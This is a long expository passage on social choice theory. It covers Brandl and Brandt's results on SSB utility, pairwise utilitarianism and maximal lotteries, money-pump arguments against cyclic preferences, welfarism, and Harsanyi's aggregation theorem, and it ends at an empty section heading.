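If x has more supporters than y, we match each supporter of y with a supporter of x, which leaves some supporters of x unmatched. We then choose z so that the unmatched people consider it good and everyone else puts it in the same class as y. As many people prefer x to z as prefer z to x, so the two tie. The unmatched people prefer z to y and everyone else is indifferent, so by strong Pareto society prefers z to y, and therefore x to y. Strong Pareto follows from the other conditions because if one supporter without opponents were not enough to put z above y, adding more supporters one at a time would never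 be enough, and the rule would violate weak Pareto.

Dropping a condition makes other rules possible. Without independence, we could give each person one vote to divide equally among the alternatives she considers good. If one person approves only x and another only y, the two alternatives tie. If the second person also approves z, y gets only half a vote and loses to x. Without Pareto indifference, we could give some alternatives a head start of up to n − 1 votes when there are n people.

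Ju (2011), in *Collectively rational voting rules for simple preferences*, also examines whether majority voting is the only way to get transitive social preferences from two-class individual preferences. According to Maniquet and Mongin, Ju's characterisation assumes equal treatment of pairs, while theirs derives it from conditions closer to Arrow's.

Maniquet and Mongin prove that if the social preference, like each person's preference, must divide the alternatives into good and bad, every rule that satisfies weak Pareto and pairwise independence has a dictator. For example, a rule that calls the alternatives with the most approvals good and the rest bad violates pairwise independence. Suppose person 1 approves only x and person 2 only z. Then x and z are good and y is bad, so society prefers x to y. If person 1 now also approves z, only z is good, and society becomes indifferent between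 x and y although nobody's preference between them has changed. The impossibility comes from restricting the social preference. It is surprising because the domain contains no free triples.

### What a third level of utility does

Brandl and Brandt show that allowing people a third indifference class is enough to bring back the impossibility. Their Theorem 3 assumes that both individual and social preferences are vNM and that the domain meets the first three richness conditions. If a rule on such a domain treats people equally and satisfies set independence and strong Pareto (including Pareto indifference and unanimous preferences between lotteries), then nobody in the domain can have more than two indifference classes.

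For the proof, suppose someone could rank a above b above c. Let two people have opposite preferences between a pair of alternatives while everyone else is indifferent among all alternatives. If person 1 prevailed on that pair, person 1 would prevail on every pair, by an argument like the one Arrow's proof uses to extend decisiveness. Person 1 would then still prevail if the two exchanged preferences, so the exchange would reverse the social preference. But equal treatment requires the social preference to stay the same, so society must be indifferent whenever the two disagree.

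Now give person 1 the ranking abc and person 2 the ranking cab. They disagree about a and c and about b and c, so society is indifferent within each pair and, by transitivity, between a and b. But both people prefer a to b and nobody prefers b to a, so strong Pareto requires society to prefer a.

The impossibility holds even with very little variety. With three alternatives, seven preferences are enough, namely total indifference and the six ways of assigning the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. Everyone who isn't totally indifferent then puts the middle alternative exactly halfway between the other two, so the impossibility arises even when people never differ in how strongly they prefer their middle alternative to their worst.

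Brandl and Brandt's Theorem 4 identifies the rules that satisfy strong Pareto and set independence when each person sorts the alternatives into two classes, good and bad. It assumes at least four alternatives and allows people to divide any four of them between the classes however they like. If society has a vNM preference, the two conditions imply that its utilities are a weighted sum of people's 0–1 utilities, with fixed positive weights. If the rule also treats people equally, the weights are equal and the rule is approval voting.

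This result determines more than Maniquet and Mongin's theorem, because it fixes society's intensities as well as its ranking. With only three alternatives, the conditions no longer fix the intensities. Suppose x, y and z have 5, 2 and 1 approvals. Approval voting puts y a quarter of the way from z to x, but another rule could satisfy the conditions and put the middle alternative halfway whenever the three totals are all different.

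Individuals' intensities play no role here. In a two-class preference, all nonzero utility differences have the same size, so the ranking determines the whole cardinal preference. This is why approval voting can satisfy set independence. None of the kindergarten children fits this domain, since each has three levels of utility. If we admit the fifth child's preferences from either profile and keep neutrality, total indifference and reversal, no rule meets the conditions of Theorem 3.

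## What becomes possible if social preferences may be cyclic?

When people have three levels of utility, the impossibility proof relies on transitive social preferences to derive a tie between two alternatives from two other ties. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and find a rule that treats people equally, satisfies strong Pareto and set independence, and works however people rank the sure alternatives. It is essentially the only such rule, and it requires everyone's preferences over lotteries to follow from their ranking alone.

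### A best lottery despite a cycle

The usual objection to cycles is that society prefers another alternative to whichever one it picks. With finitely many options, a preference has a best element in every set only if it has no cycles.

Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that mixtures change this. Take any set of lotteries that includes its boundary and all mixtures of its members. A preference has a best element there, meaning one that nothing else in the set beats, if it meets two conditions:

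- *Continuity*: a strict preference for p over q survives any sufficiently small change in p or q.
- *Convexity*: if p and q are both better than r, so is every mixture of p and q. The same holds for "worse", "at least as good" and "at most as good".

Choosing best elements also satisfies two consistency conditions that economists often require. Under *contraction*, a lottery chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set that contains it. Under *expansion*, a lottery chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the set of all mixtures of their members. Brandl and Brandt prove that a continuous choice rule satisfies both conditions exactly when it picks the best elements of some continuous and convex preference. Consistent choice of this kind therefore does not require transitivity.

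Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, study ordinary menus, where society can't mix the options. They again find a dictator when individual and social choices must satisfy contraction and expansion. But their independence condition is stronger than Arrow's, because whether society may choose x from a menu can depend only on whether each person would choose x from it. The contrast with Brandl and Brandt is therefore only partly due to mixtures.

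### Utilities for pairs

Brandl and Brandt represent preferences with *skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility*, which Peter Fishburn introduced in 1982. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries, rather than a number to each lottery. The person prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive.

*Skew-symmetric* means that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). *Bilinear* means that we can calculate the number for two lotteries from the numbers for sure alternatives. We imagine drawing one alternative from each lottery independently and take the average:

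φ(p, q) = sum over all a and b of p(a) × q(b) × φ(a, b).

Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). In an example from Brandl and Brandt, a person's utilities for three alternatives are 4, 1 and 0. Each entry in the table is the row's utility minus the column's.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| y | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| z | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Let p give each alternative a probability of 1/3, and let q yield x with probability 1/3 and z with probability 2/3. Their expected utilities are 5/3 and 4/3, so φ(p, q) = 1/3. Averaging the entries of the table with the same probabilities also gives 1/3.

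In this table, the entry for x against z is the sum of the entries for x against y and y against z. SSB utility doesn't require this. The entry for x against z could be 2, or it could be −2, which would create a cycle. *SSB utility theory* (1984) describes the approach as a generalisation of expected utility that keeps continuity and convexity but drops transitivity and the vNM independence axiom.

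SSB utility needs one further axiom, called symmetry. Fishburn motivated it by saying that p is better than q to the same degree that q is worse than p, but he was unsure whether this was a convention or a testable hypothesis. Brandl and Brandt prove that the preferences with an SSB representation are exactly those that satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry. The unit of φ is arbitrary, so intensity now means the size of one entry of φ relative to another.

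A game shows why an SSB preference always has a best lottery. Two players secretly name alternatives a and b, and the second pays the first φ(a, b). The game is the same for both players, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each can randomise so as not to lose on average, whatever the other does. These probabilities form a lottery p with φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q, so p is a best lottery. If φ takes the same value at each step of a three-alternative cycle, the game is rock, paper, scissors, and the best lottery gives each alternative a probability of 1/3.

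### Theorem 1: everyone's gaps must be equal

Suppose there are at least four alternatives, individuals and society have SSB preferences, and the domain satisfies the four richness conditions discussed earlier. If a rule treats people equally and satisfies set independence and strong Pareto for lotteries, including Pareto indifference, then Brandl and Brandt's Theorem 1 implies that everyone's preferences are *based on pairwise comparisons*. In a suitable unit, φ(a, b) is then 1 if the person prefers a to b, −1 if she prefers b to a, and 0 if she is indifferent.

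Someone with such preferences prefers lottery p to lottery q when, in independent draws from the two, p is more likely to yield the alternative she likes better. How much better it is makes no difference. The fifth child in the kindergarten ranks y above x above z. She would swap x for a lottery between y and z once the chance of y reaches about 1 per cent in the severe profile and 99 per cent in the mild one. Theorem 1 excludes both preferences because her threshold must be exactly 50 per cent. Above that, the lottery is more likely to give her something better than x than something worse.

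These preferences can be cyclic over lotteries even when the person's ranking of the sure alternatives is perfectly ordinary. Suppose she ranks a, b, c and d in that order, and consider three lotteries:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
| r | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

She prefers p to q because c beats d with probability 3/5 and loses to a with probability 2/5. She prefers q to r because q does better whenever it yields a (probability 2/5 = 10/25) and worse only when it yields d and r yields b (probability 9/25). She prefers r to p because b beats c with probability 3/5. This cycle is called the *Steinhaus–Trybula paradox*. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, published in 2018, in which people made choices of this kind. Their results make such preferences more plausible, but the theorem requires everyone to have them,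 which no experiment supports.

### Where intensities cause the contradiction

Two people from the kindergarten's range of preferences are enough to show why intensities can't differ. Everyone else is totally indifferent.

| | x | y | z | Coin toss between y and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Person 1 has the fifth child's severe preference, and person 2 has the reverse of her mild one. They disagree about every pair of sure alternatives, but both prefer the coin toss to x. Strong Pareto therefore requires society to prefer the toss too.

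Equal treatment, however, makes society indifferent between any two of the sure alternatives. Every entry in society's table for x, y and z is then 0, as is any average of them, so society is indifferent between the toss and x.

To see why equal treatment has this effect, suppose society sided with person 1 on one pair. Arrow's argument for extending her power to other pairs needs transitivity, so Brandl and Brandt use a different one. They give person 1 and person 2 exactly opposite preferences over all lotteries, with everyone else still indifferent. Whenever person 1 is indifferent between two lotteries, so is everyone else, and by Pareto indifference so is society. Fishburn and William Gehrlein had shown that an SSB preference with at least the same ties as person 1's must be her preference, its reverse, or total indifference. Since society sides with her on one pair, it must share her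 whole preference. Repeating this with other alternatives shows that she prevails on every pair, whichever alternative she prefers. If the two people exchanged preferences, the social preference would therefore reverse, but equal treatment requires it to stay the same.

It follows that two people with the same ranking of some alternatives must have the same preferences over lotteries between them. This also determines what those preferences are. Suppose someone ranks a above b above c and is indifferent between b and a lottery that yields a with probability t and c otherwise. There are two ways to turn her ranking upside down:

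- If we exchange the places of a and c, b ties with a lottery that yields c with probability t.
- If we reverse her whole preference, b still ties with the original lottery, which yields c with probability 1 − t.

Both produce the ranking cba, so they must produce the same preference, and t must be 1/2. The gap from a to b therefore equals the gap from b to c.

The gap from a to c can be determined by adding a fourth alternative, d, that is worse than the other three. The same result, applied to a, c and d, implies that the gap from a to c equals the gap from c to d. Applied to b, c and d, it implies that the gap from b to c also equals the gap from c to d. The gap from a to c therefore equals the gap from b to c, although under expected utility it would be twice as large.

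With only three alternatives, the gap from top to bottom may have a different size, but it must be the same for everyone with a strict ranking. Two people with the same strict ranking still can't differ in intensity.

The impossibility for ordinary vNM preferences with three or more levels therefore persists, given equal treatment, even if social preferences may cycle.

### Theorem 2: only weighted sums remain

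Theorem 2 shows that, with at least five alternatives and a rich domain of preferences based on pairwise comparisons, every rule that satisfies strong Pareto and set independence adds up people's SSB utilities with fixed positive weights. If we also assume equal treatment, the weights are equal, and society's φ(a, b) is the *majority margin*, which is the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. Brandl and Brandt call this rule *pairwise utilitarianism*.

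The rule satisfies set independence for the same reason that approval voting does with two classes. Each person contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the comparison of x and y, depending only on how she ranks them, so her view of z can't change her contribution.

To show that only sums work, Brandl and Brandt first prove that society's utility for a pair depends only on who prefers which alternative. They then divide the population into three groups:

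| Group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| G | x a b c y |
| H | b y c x a |
| Everyone else | c x a y b |

Consider a coin toss between x and y, and a lottery that gives a, b and c equal probabilities. Everyone is indifferent between them. In group G, for instance, x beats all three of the others and y loses to all three. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too. If g(G) is society's utility for a pair when group G prefers the first alternative and everyone else prefers the second, adding up the six comparisons gives

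g(everyone) + g(G) + g(H) − g(G and H together) = 0.

If we define the weight of a group G as half the sum of g(everyone) and g(G), the equation implies that the weight of G and H together is the sum of their separate weights. Each group's weight is therefore the total of its members' weights.

If we require only Pareto indifference instead of strong Pareto, weights can also be zero or negative. Giving everyone a weight of zero produces the null rule, which is constant because nobody's preferences affect it. Giving one person a positive weight and everyone else zero produces a dictator, and making that one weight negative produces a reversed dictator. These are the rules on Wilson's list. Strong Pareto excludes all of them because it requires society to prefer a to b whenever some people do and everyone else is indifferent, which fails when those people have zero or negative weights.

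Positive weights can still be very unequal. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first person prevails on every pair of sure alternatives unless she is indifferent between them. She isn't a dictator over all lotteries, because the others can outweigh her when she only slightly prefers p to q, as in the Steinhaus–Trybula example. Ruling out dictators over sure alternatives therefore requires equal treatment, or at least a limit on how unequal the weights can be.

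### Dividing a budget

Brandl and Brandt illustrate pairwise utilitarianism with 100 delegates who must divide a nation's tax revenue between four departments. Four parties have each made a proposal, and society may also mix the proposals. For example, an equal mixture of proposals A and B would give education 35 per cent of the revenue.

| | A | B | C | D | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
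| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 18.3% |

The delegates fall into four groups with the following rankings:

| Delegates | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 20 | B | A | C | D |
| 45 | C | A | D | B |
| 10 | D | B | C | A |

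The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A wins by 70 to 30, a margin of 40. The other margins follow in the same way:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All four proposals also form a cycle, as in the theorem of Livson and Prokopenko: A beats D, D beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

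The best mixture is 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C. In a three-way cycle, each alternative's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 10, 10 and 40. The mixture's margin against A is 1/6 × (−40) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 against B and C and 65 against D, so nothing beats the mixture. It remains the best choice if party D withdraws its proposal.

The rule that picks the best mixture is called *maximal lotteries*. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Fishburn did so independently in 1984. An alternative that beats every other by a majority gets a probability of 1. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that the best lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent.

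A second argument for the rule is based on two other conditions. If two electorates would choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together, and adding near-copies of an alternative shouldn't distort the result. Earlier work derived maximal lotteries from these conditions for an idealised electorate described only by the fraction of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends that result to finite numbers of voters.

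### Would the delegates accept the mixture?

Pairwise utilitarianism agrees with majority voting on the four proposals, but not always on mixtures. The next table gives each delegate's SSB utility for the best mixture against A, B and C.

| Delegates | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −5/6 | −1/2 | 1/3 |
| 20 | −1/2 | −5/6 | 1/3 |
| 45 | 1/2 | 5/6 | −1/3 |
| 10 | 5/6 | −5/6 | 0 |
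| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a majority vote, the mixture would beat A by 55 to 45 but lose to B by the same margin. It ties with both under pairwise utilitarianism only because the rule counts the size of each delegate's utility. Preference intensities between lotteries therefore affect the outcome, even though intensities between sure alternatives can't vary.

The rule therefore violates independence for pairs of lotteries, a condition of Le Breton and Mongin's theorems. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their possibility result would become an impossibility under that condition.

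The example also shows how strongly Theorem 1 restricts the delegates' preferences. The 25 delegates in the first group must be indifferent between C and a half-and-half mixture of A and D, which spends 25 per cent of the budget on the military. If the mixture were a lottery, they could reason that A and D are equally likely and that C is better than one and worse than the other. But society will implement the mixed budget itself, so a delegate who dislikes military spending has an obvious reason to prefer C, which spends 20 per cent on it, and she cannot express that preference within the theory.

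### Society's intensities

Individuals can't differ in the intensity of their preferences over sure alternatives, but society's preferences must have intensities. In the budget example, society prefers A to B four times as strongly as it prefers B to C, which is why C gets two thirds of the best mixture. A rule that used only which alternative won each vote would give A, B and C a third each.

No rule can satisfy the conditions if society's preferences, like those of individuals, must be based on pairwise comparisons. Suppose one person considers x good and both y and z bad, while another considers x and y good and z bad. With positive weights v and w, society's utility is v for x against y, w for y against z, and v + w for x against z. These three numbers can't all be equal.

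Society's intensities come from counting people, so they don't measure how much anyone cares. In the kindergarten, pairwise utilitarianism gives x a margin of 3 over y in both the mild and the severe profile. Brandl and Brandt describe the rule as no more utilitarian than approval voting or the Borda count. Allowing cyclic social preferences makes Pareto and independence compatible with equal treatment, but the rule's result still doesn't depend on how distressed the fifth child is.

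### Unequal weights leave a little room

Theorem 1 fails if we require only that nobody is a dictator, instead of equal treatment. Brandl and Brandt's counterexample has four alternatives and three people with weights of 2, 3 and 4. In addition to preferences based on pairwise comparisons, people may have preferences in which the gap between their best and worst alternatives is 1 + ε instead of 1, where ε is less than 1/4. Two people with the same ranking can therefore differ slightly in intensity. Adding up all three people's weighted utilities satisfies strong Pareto and set independence, and nobody is a dictator because any two people outweigh the third.

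The example works because two opposing sides never have equal weight. In the closest contests, such as 2 + 3 against 4, the winning side leads by 1. A larger gap can add at most 4ε to the losing side, which is less than 1, so it can't change the winner. With equal weights, two people who disagreed about a pair would tie, and the smallest difference in intensity would break the tie even though nobody's ranking of the pair had changed. Theorem 1 needs only one case in which society is indifferent between two alternatives and somebody isn't.

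The influence that intensity can have shrinks quickly as a larger group comes closer to treating its members equally. Suppose that none of twenty people has more than twice the weight of any other. They can form more than a million different groups, so some two groups with no members in common must differ in weight by less than a millionth of the total. To ensure that a larger gap never reverses the result between those two groups, ε must be less than about 1/26,000.

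### Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences?

Most theorists consider cyclic preferences a problem, according to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010). Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list three problems with them: they may not extend to a choice from the whole set of alternatives, other people can exploit them for money, and whoever controls the agenda can manipulate the result. Mixtures remove the first problem. The budget example illustrates the third. A chair who lets the delegates vote only on A, B and C can obtain any of them by choosing the order of the votes. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, then C wins. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

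The exploitation argument is known as the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A starts with A and pays a little to swap it for C, then pays to swap C for B, and B for A. She ends up with A again and less money. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that critics have disputed both steps of the argument, from cycles to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. The argument is also limited to cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't apply to rules whose only fault is that ties aren't transitive, like the Pareto extension rule.

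A person who sees all the trades coming can refuse some of them and escape. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore presents a version that works against people with foresight. Suppose the delegates have already adopted A and know that they will receive up to three offers, which end as soon as they accept one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Replace A with B.
3. Replace A with C.

At the last offer, they would choose C, which beats A by 55 to 45. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and B wins by 55 to 45. This makes the first offer a choice between A with a fee and B. If the fee is too small to change anyone's vote, A wins by 70 to 30, so they pay for A when they could have kept it for free by refusing every offer.

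In one of their two replies, Brandl and Brandt quote Fishburn's remark in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) that the money pump applies transitive thinking, in the form of money, to a world that is intransitive by assumption. This is not very persuasive against the version with foresight. There, the delegates pay for A when they could have had it without paying, and all of them would prefer not to pay. This objection doesn't need transitivity because it rests on a single comparison.

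Their other reply is that the pump works because the exploiter offers the options separately and never allows a choice among all the mixtures. If the delegates could choose from every mixture at once, they would pick the best one and wouldn't exchange it for any later offer. That is a good answer for an institution that can always divide its budget or use a lottery. It doesn't show that cyclic preferences are rational, because the exploiter's sequence of offers is still possible, and *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that whether someone is rational can't depend on which offers she happens to receive.

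The reply also requires the delegates to keep using pairwise utilitarianism after they have chosen. Under that rule, the best mixture ties with B, so they would not pay to exchange it for B. If they took a straight vote instead, a majority of 55 would support paying for the exchange.

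## Does comparing intensities between people remove the conflict?

Comparing intensities between people removes the conflict with independence for utilities, but not the conflict with Arrow's pairwise independence. Once we can measure one person's utility differences against another's, we can add up everyone's utilities and rank the alternatives by their totals, a rule called *utilitarianism*.

Suppose a point on one kindergarten child's scale is worth as much as a point on any other child's, so we can rank options by their total utility. As we saw at the start, x then has the higher total in the mild profile and y has the higher total in the severe one. The ranking is always complete and transitive because the totals are numbers. If somebody prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x has the higher total, so the rule satisfies strong Pareto. Comparing x and y doesn't use the utilities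 for z, so the rule also satisfies independence for utilities. No child is a dictator, since child 5 loses in the mild profile and each of the others loses in the severe one.

Sen's proof no longer works when the children's utilities share a unit, because it multiplies the fifth child's utilities by 99 and leaves the other children's alone. That would turn a loss of 1 point into a loss of 99. We can still multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or add a different constant to each child's, without changing which option has the higher total.

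But no child ranks x and y differently in the two profiles, so the rule violates pairwise independence. It also violates set independence, because multiplying one child's utilities can change the result without changing anyone's cardinal preferences. The rule depends on how much things matter to each child compared with the others, and preferences don't contain that information.

### Levels and differences

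We might be able to compare how well off two people are without being able to compare their gains and losses, or the reverse. Suppose x gives two people utilities of 1 and 9, and y gives them 4 and 4.

| | x | y | Higher total | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 1, 9 | 4, 4 | x, by 10 to 8 | y, by 4 to 1 |
| Lower the 9 to 5 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | y, by 8 to 6 | y, by 4 to 1 |
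| Add 10 to person 1's original utilities | 11, 9 | 14, 4 | x, by 20 to 18 | x, by 9 to 4 |

The second row preserves every comparison of levels, since 5 is still the highest number, but it changes the differences and reverses the order of the totals. The third row preserves every difference but changes who is worst off. Adding utilities therefore requires comparable differences, and helping the worst-off first requires comparable levels.

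The standard rule of the second kind is *leximin*. It prefers the alternative in which the worst-off person is better off. If the worst-off are equally well off in both, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin extends a principle that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for distributing income and other social goods.

d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, surveys what each kind of comparison makes possible. The table assumes unrestricted domain, independence for utilities and strong Pareto (including Pareto indifference). The last three rows also assume equal treatment.

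| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the social ranking | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Levels within each person | A separate increasing transformation for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels and differences within each person | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels between people | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Leximin and other rules that favour one position |
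| Differences between people | The same multiplier for everyone, separate constants | Utilitarianism |
| Levels and differences between people | The same multiplier and constant for everyone | Utilitarianism, leximin, mixtures and others |

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the utilitarian result in 1977. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, give a stronger version that needs only weak Pareto, equal treatment and invariance to adding a separate constant to each person's utilities. For example, the lists 9, 1 and 4, 6 both add up to 10. Under equal treatment, we can reorder the second list as 6, 4. We then subtract 6 from the first person's utility in both lists and 1 from the second person's, which leaves 3, 0 and 0, 3. These are the same numbers in a different order, so the original lists tie. With more people, we repeat the steps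 until both lists contain only zeros.

If list A has a higher total than list B, we can divide the difference equally and add a share to each person's utility in B. The new list ties with A and is better for everyone than B. By weak Pareto, the new list is better than B, so A is also better than B.

When only levels are comparable, strong Pareto and equal treatment imply that one position always prevails, such as that of the worst-off or the median person. d'Aspremont describes this as an analogue of Arrow's theorem. The dictator is now a position that different people can occupy. We can also require *separability*, which means that people who are as well off in one alternative as in another don't affect how society ranks the two. That leaves only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which favours the best-off first. A very weak requirement to care about equality then excludes leximax.

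If we treat the kindergarten scores as comparable levels, leximin and utilitarianism choose the same alternative in both profiles. In the mild profile, both choose x. The worst-off child has 99 under either alternative, and the second worst-off has 100 under x and 99 under y. In the severe profile, both choose y, since the worst-off child has 1 under x and 99 under y. The two rules disagree if the fifth child's utility for x is 98. The other four then gain 4 points in total from x and she loses 2, so utilitarianism favours x. Leximin favours y, and would even if a million children each gained a point from x.

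When both levels and differences are comparable, more rules are possible. Kevin Roberts gave the example of a weighted average of mean utility and the worst-off person's utility. This rule violates separability, because one person's utility can affect the mean and the minimum differently. With at least three people, separability, strong Pareto, equal treatment and the weak concern for equality leave only leximin and rules that prefer whichever alternative has the higher total utility. If we also require that small changes in utilities not cause jumps in the social ranking, only utilitarianism remains.

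### The welfarism theorem

Another theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers underlies these results. If a rule has an unrestricted domain and satisfies independence for utilities and Pareto indifference, a single ordering of lists of utilities determines every social ranking. So if x and y give people the same utilities in one profile as z and w do in another, society must rank x against y as it ranks z against w. Such a rule conforms to *welfarism*, the doctrine that only people's welfare matters.

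To prove this, let x and z give everyone the utilities in list u, and y and w those in list v. We use another alternative, e, to connect the two profiles.

1. Give e the utilities in u alongside x. By Pareto indifference, x and e tie, so society ranks x against y as it ranks e against y.
2. Give both y and w the utilities in v. They tie, so society ranks e against y as it ranks e against w.
3. Give both e and z the utilities in u. They tie, so society ranks e against w as it ranks z against w.

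Each step changes only utilities that don't bear on the pair carried over from the previous step, so independence allows us to combine them.

Sen objected that this excludes morally relevant facts. In an example that d'Aspremont quotes, a rich person has a utility of 10 and a poor person has 4. A redistributive tax would change these to 8 and 7. In a second case, a cheerful motorcyclist has 10 and a miserable pedestrian has 4. If the motorcyclist falls into a ditch, the motorcyclist drops to 8 and the pedestrian, who enjoys the sight, rises to 7. In both cases the total rises from 14 to 15 and the worst-off person gains, so utilitarianism and leximin favour the accident as well as the tax. Under any welfarist rule, a society that prefers the tax must also prefer the accident.

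One response is to define welfare so that malicious pleasure doesn't count. Blackorby and colleagues favour a broad definition that includes health, liberty, understanding and good relationships. This makes welfarism more plausible, but vNM utilities measured from people's actual choices may then be the wrong input.

Giving up Pareto indifference doesn't avoid the objection either. In 1980, Roberts announced a version of the theorem that replaced it with weak Pareto and a weak continuity condition. His conditions should imply that there is a continuous function of people's utilities that rises when everyone's utility rises, and that society prefers x to y whenever the function is higher for x. Facts other than utilities could then decide only between alternatives to which the function gives equal values.

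Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, found that the continuity condition was too weak. In his two-person counterexample, many of society's indifference curves approach the point where both utilities are 0. A continuous function would have to give all these curves the same value, although some points on them are better for both people than others. Hammond repaired the theorem with a stronger condition, which requires the same small margin of continuity to work for every profile and every pair of alternatives. The repaired version covers most kinds of comparison, but not the kind in which utilities can be positive or negative and only their ratios have meaning.

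### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities that uses only one profile, so it doesn't need independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose each person and society rank lotteries by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. If society also satisfies strong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all positive.

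An example with two people shows why:

| | x | y | z | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Society | a | b | 0 | ? |

A lottery that yields x with probability 0.3, y with probability 0.6 and z with probability 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.3 for person 1 and 0.6 for person 2. Both are indifferent between this lottery and m, so society must be too. Society's utility for m is therefore 0.3a + 0.6b, the sum of the two people's utilities weighted by a and b.

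We can plot each lottery as a point, with person 1's expected utility on one axis and person 2's on the other. Society's utility depends only on the point, since both people are indifferent between lotteries at the same point. Mixing two lotteries gives a point on the straight line between their points, and society's expected utility changes at a constant rate along that line. Society's indifference curves are therefore parallel straight lines, and their slope gives the ratio of the weights.

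The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If we double person 1's utilities and halve her weight, society's preference stays the same, so equal weights have no meaning until we choose a unit for each person's utility. Because the weights can adjust in this way, the theorem doesn't contradict Mongin's dictatorship result, in which the weights had to stay fixed when utilities were rescaled. Harsanyi's weights can change from one profile to another, but a rule that covers every profile must specify how they change.

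Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, uses Harsanyi's theorem to derive weighted sums from five conditions modelled on Arrow's. He avoids a dictator because his group utility function takes each person's utilities on a fixed scale, and its weights express comparisons between people. He also gives an example that casts doubt on the result:

| | Heads | Tails |
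|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Person 1 gets 1, person 2 gets 0 | Person 1 gets 0, person 2 gets 1 |
| Lottery B | Both get 1 | Both get 0 |

Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 from either lottery, so society must be indifferent. But someone might prefer B because it never leaves one person ahead of the other. A defender of the theorem could say that if inequality makes people's lives worse, their utilities should already reflect this. Anyone who objects to inequality even when it makes nobody's life worse has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

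### Is a sum of vNM utilities a sum of welfare?

Sen argued that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, and John Weymark later developed the objection. The theorem adds up vNM utilities, but utilitarianism adds up welfare, and the two sums can rank outcomes differently. For example, if everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare and society gives people equal weights, the theorem's sum is the sum of the square roots of welfare rather than total welfare.

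| | Person 1's welfare | Person 2's welfare | Total welfare | Total vNM utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 25 | 0 | 25 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 18 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Society prefers y, although x has more total welfare. Every assumption of Harsanyi's theorem can hold here. Each person is cautious about welfare and would accept 6.25 for certain instead of a coin toss between 25 and 0. Society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities that reflect this caution, so it gives priority to the worse-off.

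Harsanyi's defenders can deny that welfare and vNM utility differ in this way. The philosopher John Broome called it *Bernoulli's hypothesis* that one lottery is better for someone than another exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. If that is true, vNM utilities measure differences in welfare, and the square-root example is impossible. Pearce's argument about sacrifices on "tails" and gains on "heads" supports this view by giving a reason to regard equal vNM gains as equally important to the person.

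Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, answers a related objection of Weymark's, that Harsanyi isn't justified in choosing a scale on which to add utilities. If we replace each utility u with e^u, multiplying the new utilities gives the same ranking as adding the old ones. Nebel concludes that utilitarians needn't insist on addition, because their theory is about how amounts of welfare combine, not which arithmetic represents this. This answers the objection about scale, but it doesn't show that preferences between lotteries reveal amounts of welfare. Given its assumptions, Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a good argument for adding vNM utilities, but it is an argument for adding welfare only if we also accept Bernoulli's hypothesis.

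### Where could the comparisons come from?

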